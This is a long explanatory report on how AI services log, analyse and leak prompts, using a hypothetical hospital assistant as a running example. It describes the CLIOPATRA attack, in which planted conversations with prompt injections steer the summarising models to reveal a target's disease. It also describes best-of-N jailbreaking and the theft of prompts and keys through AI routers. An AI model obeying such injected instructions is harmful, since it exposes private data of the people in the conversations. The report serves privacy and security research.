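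With the default setting, the entry for the nurse's question about ibuprofen might show the time, the model version, 900 tokens in, 30 tokens out and one call to the interaction check. An engineer could see from such entries that the assistant had become slow or expensive, or had stopped checking interactions, but would not learn that Mrs Lind had taken an overdose. A log like this may still satisfy Article 12, which doesn't mention prompts.

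However, a default protects only those who leave it alone. Developers don't have to follow OpenTelemetry's conventions, and one who is struggling with a strange reply has a good reason to turn on text recording and may forget to turn it off. Text can also be recorded in other fields, for example when an error message quotes the request that caused the error. Apple's design prevents both mistakes because a developer cannot create a new way for data to leave the machine by changing a setting.

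Log entries can also be sent to other systems. Anthropic is testing a feature that exports OpenTelemetry records to a monitoring service the customer chooses. That service's retention and access rules then apply to the exported records, regardless of what the customer agreed with Anthropic.

### The evidence that goes missing

Minimal records make it harder for operators to investigate when something goes wrong. With only metadata, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not have learned why the agents took part.

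Providers also lose some of their ability to stop an attack under way. Anthropic argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough to catch misuse spread over many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that the company's existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

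Recording too little may harm the customer. According to Anthropic, some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief using the hospital's access key looks like the hospital, and if neither the provider nor the hospital keeps any text, the hospital may not notice the theft until it is billed for the thief's use.

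These are plausible reasons for keeping text, but the companies giving them have to justify an unpopular rule. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, but it doesn't say how many attacks its stored text revealed that a check of each request would have missed. That number is important because the 30-day rule exposes every affected customer's prompts in order to catch a few customers.

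Minimisers reply that metadata can often show a provider whose text to start storing, as the distillation cases suggest, though this comes too late if the attack has already ended. They add that most stored conversations will never help an investigation. If ten of the hospital's 730,000 conversations in a year helped an investigation, the hospital would have guarded the other 729,990 without any benefit, and a thief would take those too.

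Both companies now offer a compromise in which the customer keeps the text. In OpenAI's version, called Private Safety Processing, software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only the type of activity it has found. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share them if it wants to appeal. Anthropic's version likewise sends alerts to the customer's staff. (How software can examine text that the provider's employees cannot read belongs to the third view.)

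Storing the text in the customer's cloud account instead of with the provider at best partly meets the goal of recording as little as possible. The text still exists, and a thief who breaks into that account will find it. The arrangement also works poorly if the customer is the attacker, who has no reason to share anything with the provider.

### When the record moves elsewhere

If a provider declines to store data, the record may also end up with someone who protects it less carefully. A model's chain of thought tends to contain more private detail than its answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide most of this reasoning from users, partly so that competitors can't train their own models on it. But the model may need the reasoning again at the next turn, so someone has to keep it until then. To avoid paying to store it themselves, the providers encrypted it and returned it to the customer's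 software, which sent it back with the next request.

Customers therefore held encrypted blocks of text that they could not read. Some published transcripts of their agents' work, for instance so that others could reproduce an experiment, and these transcripts included the encrypted blocks. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) collected 6,708 such transcripts from GitHub and Hugging Face and found a way to recover the hidden text. They obtained 367 personal details and 182 credentials from 315,320 blocks.

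Some of the transcripts came from benchmark tests in which the agent worked for an invented person with a made-up passport and payment card, so the figures for genuine user sessions are more informative. Sensitive items from those sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. About 5% of all the transcripts contained at least one real sensitive item. These counts are approximate because the researchers used a language model to label the recovered text and had no original to compare it with. They deleted the secrets after counting them.

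Users who removed names and passwords before publishing a session were little safer than those who didn't, because they could remove them only from the visible text. Some users asked the agent to clean up the session, and the model then listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning to work out what to remove. In real sessions, 64 of the 704 sensitive items the researchers recovered appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some of these may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions, and others may have survived a clean-up.

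Panfilov and colleagues reported the problem to the providers before publishing. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the same attacks later stopped working. The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported a related weakness in May 2026, but by his account the providers did not acknowledge that it had any security implications. The providers' fixes do not remove the blocks from transcripts that people have already published or copied. Panfilov and colleagues advise publishers to strip all reasoning blocks if the agent has seen anything private, and warn users never to treat encrypted reasoning as confidential storage.

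One proposed remedy is for providers to store the reasoning on their own servers, instead of sending it to customers in encrypted form, and give customers only a random identifier. A published transcript would then contain no reasoning to decrypt. This costs more and creates a central store of very private text, which people who favour minimal recording want to avoid. It would also be hard to combine with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic currently lists its reasoning feature as fully eligible for ZDR, and a customer could have had that protection while its own software collected the encrypted reasoning blocks.

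Minimisers would choose another option from the same paper, in which the provider deletes the model's reasoning after each answer instead of storing it or returning it. Some providers already offer this. The model has to begin every turn without its earlier reasoning, which could slow down a long task or cause it to repeat mistakes. Minimisers can fairly add that the leaks don't count against their view, because the providers had kept all the data and changed only who stored it.

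The same distinction helps decide where to keep a necessary record. If the hospital must be able to show what the assistant advised, it could copy the advice into the patient's chart and delete the chat. The chart already has rules about who may read it and how long it must be kept. But the hospital would lose the nurse's exact question and the note the assistant retrieved, and without them it could not find out why the advice was wrong.

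## The case for analysing records without anyone reading them

Before the hospital deletes its chats, it could have software read them and count what nurses ask about. Managers might then learn that 400 conversations last month were about painkillers for patients on blood thinners, without learning that one of those patients was Mrs Lind. Research and safety teams at AI companies favour this approach because they want to learn from millions of transcripts, which is more than people could read, and many contain things users would not want a stranger to see.

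With this approach, a thief can still steal the text before the software has processed it, and analysts can't open an entry to check a detail. But the operator can notice habits and problems that no single transcript would reveal. Whether the approach is worthwhile depends largely on how well a summary of many conversations hides each one.

### From conversations to clusters

Much of the public evidence concerns Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights), a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system turns raw conversations into short descriptions of groups of conversations.

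In the first step, *facet extraction*, a small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is a facet. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so the nurse's question might become "asks whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen". Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

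The next step is *clustering*. Another model converts each facet into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The nurse's question would probably be grouped with other questions about drug interactions.

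Clio then drops every cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. Sixty questions from one nurse about one patient might be enough conversations, but Clio would still drop the cluster because they all came from one account.

For each remaining cluster, a larger model writes a title and a two-sentence *summary*. It works from a sample of the cluster's facets, plus some from other clusters for contrast. Anthropic again tells the model to omit private information.

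The last safeguard is a *privacy audit*, in which a model scores every summary from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the summary points to one person, 3 means it narrows the search to a few thousand people, and 5 means it contains no identifying detail. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2 and arranges the rest in a hierarchy of topics for analysts to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. At that rate, the hospital could process a year of chats for about $360.

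Clio processes the conversations in a restricted environment, where they remain in readable form. A small number of authorised Anthropic staff can enter this environment and read them, but access rules keep other analysts out.

### How much private detail survives

Tamkin and colleagues considered formal privacy guarantees hard to apply to free-text descriptions, so they measured leaks instead. They ran the auditing model on 5,000 conversations at several stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. This fell to about 1.5% after facet extraction, and none of the final cluster summaries scored below 4. They also tested the auditing model on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details such as names and addresses, and it classified 98% correctly.

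These are good results for accidental leaks, but the test didn't include an attacker. A model that scores a summary in isolation also can't account for what a reader already knows about one of the patients.

How a system writes its summaries also greatly affects how much they leak. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted canaries such as fake email addresses and phone numbers in 3,000 synthetic conversations. The summaries quoted example conversations, and 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries leaked at least one. Clio's summaries describe conversations instead of quoting them, so this figure isn't an estimate for Clio, but it shows what could happen if an engineer added a few real quotations to make a report more vivid.

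Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and redacted the summaries, and no canary got through. But the redaction patterns included the canaries' own formats, so the test doesn't show that redaction would catch information with no fixed format, such as a nurse's description of a patient. The safeguards also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, and Mehta didn't test the two safeguards separately.

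In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR design studies with its system (Anthropic, 2026). Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and the researchers received clusters and counts but no conversations. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

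Because nobody could read the conversations, the researchers found it hard to check whether a cluster's description matched the conversations in it. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company discarded all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. The appendix also warns against making the model name a problem in every conversation, since the model will name one even where nothing went wrong. If the hospital asked what mistake its assistant made in each chat, it would get an alarming report even when the assistant had done well.

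Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. The company also gave the clusters to a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source program because some of the program's distinctive wording remained in the summary. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the program, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

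The Imperial team worked from finished clusters. An attacker who adds conversations before the system runs has more options, and we can learn little about those from the audit.

### An attack with planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker of this kind on a local copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one. They ran the copy with Qwen, Gemma, LLaMA and Claude models. They added an invented medical conversation, which gave a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease, to a random sample of real WildChat chats. They repeated the attack for 100 such targets, and each time the attacker tried to learn the disease.

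The attacker has to know the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, as a relative or colleague might well do. The experiments also assume that the attacker has a list of the possible diseases, knows which models the system uses and its minimum cluster size, and can see the published clusters.

With this information, the attacker writes a chat that resembles the target's and submits it 49 times, one fewer than the 50 chats a cluster needs to be published. The chat contains a prompt injection, instructions aimed at the models inside the system. These are meant to carry the planted text through facet extraction unchanged, and then to make the summarising model include the target's disease. If the target's chat joins the planted ones, the cluster reaches 50 and the system publishes its summary. Otherwise, the cluster isn't published. The attacker then searches the published summaries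 for the target's known age, gender and symptom to find the disease.

The attack can work only if the disease remains in the extracted facets. It remained in 49% of them with Claude and 73% with Qwen. Clio's instructions to the model mention names, places and contact details but not diseases, so the model arguably obeyed them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Clio paper claims to protect privacy in a much broader sense. Removing diseases from the summaries would be a difficult solution, because a health researcher would want them there.

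The table gives the results for a sample of 1,000 chats and an attacker who knows the target's age, gender and one symptom. For comparison, a Claude model that guessed from those facts without seeing any clusters named the right disease for 22% of the targets.

| Result (%) | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets whose chat joined the planted ones | 89 | 46 | 52 | 43 |
| Correct diseases, if the attacker searches for keywords and otherwise guesses | 71 | 37 | 37 | 34 |
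| Correct diseases, if a language model reads the clusters for the attacker | 81 | 44 | 42 | 39 |
| Targets for which a cautious attacker gives an answer | 65 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Share of the cautious attacker's answers that are correct | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A cautious attacker answers only when a published summary matches the target and names a disease. The abstract reports success in "up to 65%" of cases, which appears to be this attacker's figure for Qwen. The figure for Claude, the family for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, is 17%. The attacker's caution makes the attack worse for the people it affects, because they can be almost sure of the answer. Guessing alone would have been right for about four of the 17 Claude targets.

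Anthropic designed the system for millions of chats, so Annamalai and colleagues also tested samples larger than 1,000, this time with an attacker who knows five symptoms. With Claude models, the cautious attacker got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The rate falls because the target's chat becomes less likely to be grouped with the planted ones as the sample grows. Two targets out of 100 are too few for a precise rate, but both answers were correct, and the attack would have exposed both people if they had been real patients.

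Annamalai and colleagues left the privacy audit out of these runs and tested it separately. With 1,000 chats and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker had learned the disease from 163 clusters across the four families. The auditor would not have removed any of them, and it gave more than half a perfect 5. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places and that age and gender are common facts, but an attacker who already knows the patient doesn't need a name.

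A human reviewer might still notice an odd summary, so Annamalai and colleagues also built a stealthy version whose summaries look like ordinary requests for help with research. With Claude, the cautious attacker got answers for 25% of targets, compared with 26% with the original version. The method also works outside medicine. It recovered an API key from 56 of 100 invented programming chats, although these were an easy case because the chats had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

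Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and described fixes it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access to the system. In its appendix, Anthropic says it considers planted conversations impractical because it publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight cluster and get past both software and human reviewers.

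Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or their acquaintances, could know a study's design in advance. They add that malicious actors already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations, and they doubt better filters will be enough without a formal guarantee.

Sampling also protects the target, however many chats the attacker plants. Suppose a study draws one conversation in 1,000. The attacker would need about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only one chance in 1,000 of being included. An attack on one named person through Anthropic's published studies therefore seems unlikely to succeed. The hospital would be easier to attack if it summarised all of its 60,000 monthly chats, because every target would be in the data and any nurse could add to it. A higher minimum size would make the attacker submit more chats, perhaps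 from more accounts, but wouldn't prevent the attack.

Sorting chats into fixed categories gives an attacker fewer ways to extract private details. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, assigns chats predefined labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. No model writes a free-text summary that could reveal a patient's disease. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker could still push a rare label over the threshold by planting chats, but they didn't test this.

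### Differential privacy

A threshold can reveal a secret even if every summary is harmless. Suppose the hospital publishes a list of topics and hides those with fewer than 50 chats. An attacker wants to know whether a colleague has asked the assistant about a certain rare disease, and is confident that nobody else has. The attacker submits 49 chats about the disease, then checks whether the topic appears on the list to learn whether the colleague asked about it.

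*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding randomness, so that no single conversation has much effect on what the operator publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition, which requires that

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are any two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation. M is the procedure that turns a set into a published result, and E is any group of possible results, such as all lists that include the rare disease. The inequality must hold whichever of the two sets contains the extra conversation. ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much that conversation can change the probability of a result. A smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which can be zero.

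The hospital's threshold fails this test because the topic appears with probability 1 if the colleague asked and 0 if she didn't, and 1 is greater than e^ε times 0 for every value of ε.

The hospital can repair the rule by adding a random whole number to the count before comparing it with 50. It draws the number from the discrete Laplace distribution, in which zero is the most likely value and each step away from zero divides the probability by e^ε. If the colleague asked, the true count is 50 and the topic appears whenever the random number is 0 or more, which has probability 1/(1 + e^−ε). If she didn't, the true count is 49 and the random number must be at least 1, which has probability e^−ε/(1 + e^−ε). The first probability is e^ε times the second.

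| ε | Topic appears if she asked | Topic appears if she did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 148 |

An attacker who was 50% sure beforehand could be at most 52.5% sure after seeing the topic if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the attacker could be almost certain. The limit holds however many chats the attacker plants, because the inequality covers every possible set of conversations.

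Stronger privacy requires more noise. With ε at 0.1, the random number typically moves the count by about 14. That hardly matters for a topic with 5,000 chats, but it can hide a topic with 50 or make a false one of that size appear.

### Applying it to text

Adding noise to the counts does not protect the wording of a summary. Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, therefore keeps the conversations away from the model that writes the summaries. It clusters them with a differentially private form of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the summary.

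Planted instructions can't make that model reveal a patient's note, because it receives only a few keywords. The fixed list needs protection too, so Liu and colleagues build it either from public data or using part of the privacy budget. The system's total ε is the sum of the ε values of all its steps.

The protection removes much of the detail. On a public set of chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio with no formal privacy guarantee. Without any noise, Urania captured about 91% of the copy's topics. At the loosest privacy setting it captured 72%, and at the strictest only 8%, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which placed many centres far from any real conversations.

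Even the strictest setting offers a weak guarantee. Its ε values add up to 5, which would allow the ratio of 148 in the last row of the table. When a language model compared the two systems' summaries, it chose Urania's as better 62 to 70% of the time, but it gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, with diseases as the keywords. Between 15% and 51% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct with ε at 25, depending on the model family, and between 58% and 100% with ε at 50. Both values of ε are far too high for a useful privacy guarantee, since e^25 is about 72 billion. The noise still helped, because it sometimes put a disease that no patient had into a summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the answers. Kairouz, who works at Google, co-wrote both papers, so the comparison between a rival's product and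 Google's own isn't independent.

Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately, but people tend to have several. A patient with a chronic illness might discuss it with a chatbot 20 times. In the worst case, the limit for all 20 conversations is e^(20ε), so an ε of 0.1 per conversation would protect the patient only as well as an overall ε of 2.

### Keeping more detail

Later work at Google, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), tries to get more useful results from the same privacy budget by asking analysts to state their questions in advance. An analyst might want to know which symptoms patients report and which tests doctors suggest for each. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer the questions, here symptom and test, and the system builds a tree of categories for each attribute. The system keeps a category found in the data only if its count is high enough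 after noise is added, and a model fills gaps from general knowledge.

SHIP then publishes the categories and a synthetic table. The table's rows describe no real conversation, but combinations such as "chest pain" and "heart scan" should occur about as often as in the real data. Analysts can query the table any number of times without using more of the privacy budget. On WildChat, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best competing private method on questions with definite answers. It still had trouble with long conversations that switch between topics, which is a drawback for security because an attacker may steer a model gradually over many turns. Analysts also have to know beforehand what they want to ask, and investigators of the Hugging Face break-in often didn't know.

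Chen and colleagues mention another Google system, in which the model reads conversations inside a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that shields data even from the machine's administrators. This hardware would replace access rules like Clio's with a technical barrier, somewhat as Apple does on its servers.

Urania has moved from public test data to a real product. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They obtained about 800 clusters in five broad categories, such as marketing and education, without looking at any images or individual prompts. They left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

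Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a total privacy budget of at most 0.04 for all their aggregate statistics. At that level, one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%, a far stricter limit than any in Urania's first tests. The size of the dataset helps, because clusters averaged roughly 2,600 conversations, and even if the whole budget were used on one count, the noise would typically move it by about 35. The same noise would make the count for a topic with 50 chats at the hospital almost useless. The guarantee only limits how much any one conversation can affect the result, so it doesn't support Tucker-Ray and colleagues' claim that it makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data.

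### What totals cannot show

The inequality that protects a patient's privacy also makes a single attack hard to detect. Suppose the hospital sets up an alarm for the doctored letter from the outside clinic, using only differentially private results. If ε is 1, δ is 0 and the alarm goes off on 1% of ordinary days, one malicious conversation can raise the chance of an alarm to at most about 2.7%. Better software can't raise this limit, because it applies to every calculation from the published results. An attack that takes 1,000 conversations may still be easy to detect.

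Clio has no such mathematical limit, but Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clusters that show no misuse therefore don't prove that nobody is misusing the model.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off some privacy protections, namely the minimum cluster size and the audit, and lets a small group of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which users of many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers, which had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

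For security, Anthropic uses the software to choose which conversations people should read. This exposes far fewer users than letting staff browse freely, but it requires the provider to keep the text and a way to find the account. The searches exclude customers with zero data retention, so a campaign run through their accounts would not appear in the clusters.

Totals are least useful when the question concerns one person. If Mrs Lind received ibuprofen and bled, the hospital could learn from the clusters that nurses often ask about painkillers and blood thinners, but it would still need the original entry to find out what the assistant had told her nurse.

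## How stored prompts leak, and how much redaction helps

To find out what the assistant told Mrs Lind's nurse, the hospital has to keep the original chat, and someone may steal it. The danger depends on how often stored prompts leak and how much a thief could learn from redacted prompts.

### Databases left open

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's own systems. Early in 2026 an independent researcher found a similar mistake at Chat & Ask AI, an app that offers several companies' models. The developer had set the database's access rules wrongly, so the researcher could reach about 300 million messages.

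302.ai, a Hong Kong service that resells access to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, left an online storage folder open to the public, probably by accident. According to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, the folder contained 17.6 million files. Images, video and audio took up most of the space. More than 144,000 files, fewer than 1% of the total, were chat logs with prompts, replies and timestamps. Some of these logs included birth dates, contact details and home addresses. Another 26,000 compressed files held conversations and the documents users had attached.

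Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot that a maker of sex dolls ran through 302.ai. The people who wrote to that chatbot had probably never heard of 302.ai, so they could not judge how well it would protect their messages.

These figures describe what researchers could reach. Nobody has shown publicly that a thief copied any of the three collections, and Cybernews has no evidence of a theft at 302.ai. But Cybernews found the folder on 2 August 2026, told the company on 11 August and saw that it was closed on 8 September. During those 37 days, anyone else who found the folder could have downloaded everything. The storage system's access records might show whether someone did, if 302.ai had turned them on, but the company had not replied to Cybernews when the article appeared.

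Deleting logs quickly gives limited protection if the log server is left open. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an open log server that its researchers found in 2025 at Vyro AI, which makes the image app ImagineArt and two chatbots. The server held only two to seven days of logs, but new entries kept arriving. Search engines that list internet-connected devices had indexed it in mid-February, and Cybernews discovered it on 22 April. A thief who copied the log every two days between those dates would have collected about nine weeks of prompts. The log also contained tokens that keep users signed in, which a thief could have used to take over accounts and read their full chat histories, including chats that the log server had already deleted.

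The hospital can't use these cases to estimate how likely its own log is to leak. It would need to know how many operators store prompts and how many of them leak some in a given year, and nobody has either number. Researchers find open databases by scanning the internet, so they find this mistake much more often than they find a dishonest employee or a stolen administrator's password. News reports also leave out operators that never leak and thefts that nobody notices. The sizes of the leaks are hard to compare because one report counts log entries, another counts messages and the third counts files.

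### Two million prompts with fake secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, tested what happens to prompts inside AI providers' systems, which a scan for open databases can't show. Between July and November 2026, he planted traceable secrets, called canaries, in nearly two million requests to AI services. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each request carried a one-time web address, a fake login and a real key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. If anyone used a secret, he knew which request they had seen.

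Customers reach many of the services through a *router*, a company that offers hundreds of models through one interface and passes each request to a provider that runs the chosen model. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* says the test prompts went through OpenRouter, one of the largest routers. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* also names Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake as companies that passed requests on. Dragos used error messages and image downloads to map about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it could not identify.

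Moore found signs of a break-in at at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours, then used them to make tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They searched the accounts for files and passwords, and tried to run AI models at the account owner's expense. None of the three providers knew of the problem until Dragos told them. The thieves had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers handled those alongside the fake ones.

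Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model, because the provider had rejected them. Moore concludes that the thieves copied the requests where they entered the provider's systems. If so, deleting prompts after answering them would have made no difference, because the thieves already had copies. The thefts are therefore stronger evidence for removing secrets before a prompt leaves the customer's computer than against keeping logs.

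Someone stole stored prompts from Together AI, one of the providers involved. ENTER.CO reports that, according to the company, an AI coding agent exposed a password for one of its GitHub repositories, and an outsider used it to download samples of prompts from June and July. Two other providers described different failures. Phala said an attacker had broken into a request-processing server on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita said a configuration mistake had sent some requests to MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, for more than five months.

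OpenRouter removed all three from its service, according to ENTER.CO, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the removed providers. The removed providers may not be the three where Moore saw signs of a break-in, since Novita describes a routing mistake.

Resellers leaked prompts without any break-in. Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using the secrets in them. Several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with the marketplace's standard logging tools. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes an earlier study of free routers, in which 17 routers used decoy AWS credentials that had passed through them. One also emptied a cryptocurrency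 wallet whose key the researchers had planted.

### Links opened despite zero retention

Moore also saw a Chinese laboratory's systems open the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so the setting gave no visible protection. The marked requests may have taken different routes, which could explain the higher share.

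Moore later told Reuters that the laboratory was MiniMax. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that an internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the links two to three days after he sent them. This happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently. One affected company, Atlas Cloud, had chosen MiniMax's Singapore data centres so that its customers' data would not be processed in China.

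MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. It also said it had found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that customers' conversations had reached third parties.

This explanation fits the regular visits from Singapore, and Atlas Cloud called it consistent with its own findings. If it is right, attack-detection software stored part of the prompts that customers had asked not to have stored. Opening a private link can also do harm, for example by using up a single-use password-reset link.

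But the explanation doesn't cover everything Moore found. One secret link turned up in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore sent it. After the regular visits appeared to stop on 22 October, someone tried to download private collections of code that the requests had mentioned. Nobody has established who that was or whether they got anything, and MiniMax's public statement did not address the Feishu link or the attempted downloads.

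### What the canaries cannot show

The experiment detects a leak only when someone uses a canary, by trying a planted key or opening a planted link. It probably undercounts leaks, because someone who copied a prompt and sold the text would go undetected. It also used bait that thieves can turn into money, so it can't show whether anyone would read a prompt without a key or link, such as a nurse's question about ibuprofen.

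The results don't give a leak rate for AI providers either. About 200 stolen keys in nearly two million requests is roughly one in 10,000, but the thieves took them from one provider in a few weeks, and Moore chose which routes to test. With a different mix of providers, the rate could have been zero or far higher. The MiniMax case also shows that a program may open a link without any person having read the prompt around it.

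The experiment shows that some providers' zero data retention (ZDR) settings failed, and that customers who chose the setting had no way to notice. In Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Moore warns that a privacy setting "only binds the first hop". When the router passes a request to a provider, and the provider passes it to someone else, each of them can read the text.

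OpenRouter has since withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models), some only as a precaution. It plans to keep using canaries to check where requests go. Moore advises customers to run models on their own computers where they can, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider. Dealing directly removes the companies in between, but the hospital would still have to trust the provider's promise or test it with canaries.

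### How redaction works

Redaction can make leaks less harmful even if they are hard to predict. A hospital that redacts a chat just before storing it protects only its own log. Redacting the chat before sending it to the model also protects against theft from the model's provider, but the model then has to work with the altered text.

*Pattern matching* is the simplest way to find sensitive items. A program searches for text in a known form, such as an email address or the fixed opening letters of an AWS key. It is fast and predictable, but it can't find the surname "Lind", because surnames have no fixed form. It also misses secrets in unusual places. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives an example from an agent's log. A command that listed the running programs also printed a key for a cloud AI service, which was a fallback value in the middle of a long instruction. A filter that looks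 for the word "key" followed by an equals sign and the secret would have missed it.

A *trained recogniser* is a model that has learned from labelled examples to mark names, places and dates. It uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise "Lind" after "Mrs" as a surname. It works less well on text unlike its training examples, such as a nurse's abbreviations. It might also leave "bed 12" unmarked, which identifies the patient to anyone who works on the ward.

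The operator must also decide what to replace each item with. If every name becomes "[NAME]", a reader can't tell the patient from her daughter. With *consistent substitutes*, the operator gives each person or thing its own replacement, so that Mrs Lind is "Patient 1" throughout the chat. A reader can then follow what happened without knowing who she is.

### Redacting an agent's transcript

For agents that work on a customer's own computer, SlotGuard replaces sensitive items with consistent substitutes before the transcript goes to the model's provider. It puts the real values back when the agent runs a command on that computer.

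Xia and Park distinguish information that identifies someone, such as an email address or a file path, from secrets that give access, such as passwords. If an agent opens a file named "layoff_bob.pdf" in the legal folder of Alice's computer, SlotGuard hides the names of Alice, her company and the file, but the provider can still see that the file is a PDF in a folder called "legal". SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with fake values in the same format, so commands that contain them still look normal to the model.

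SlotGuard replaces identifying items with substitutes calculated using a secret key that changes every session. Alice's email address, for example, has the same substitute throughout one session and a different one in the next. Someone who steals both transcripts can't link them by comparing the substitutes, although the remaining text may still reveal the connection. SlotGuard also keeps a record of which protected values have appeared, so that it can catch later fragments and altered versions of them.

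Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions. Simpler methods that used typed placeholders or fake values without SlotGuard's memory left 23.5% of the credentials recoverable, mostly because a credential had been split up or embedded in other text. SlotGuard left none recoverable, and it also removed all the sensitive parts the researchers had marked in 9,229 file paths.

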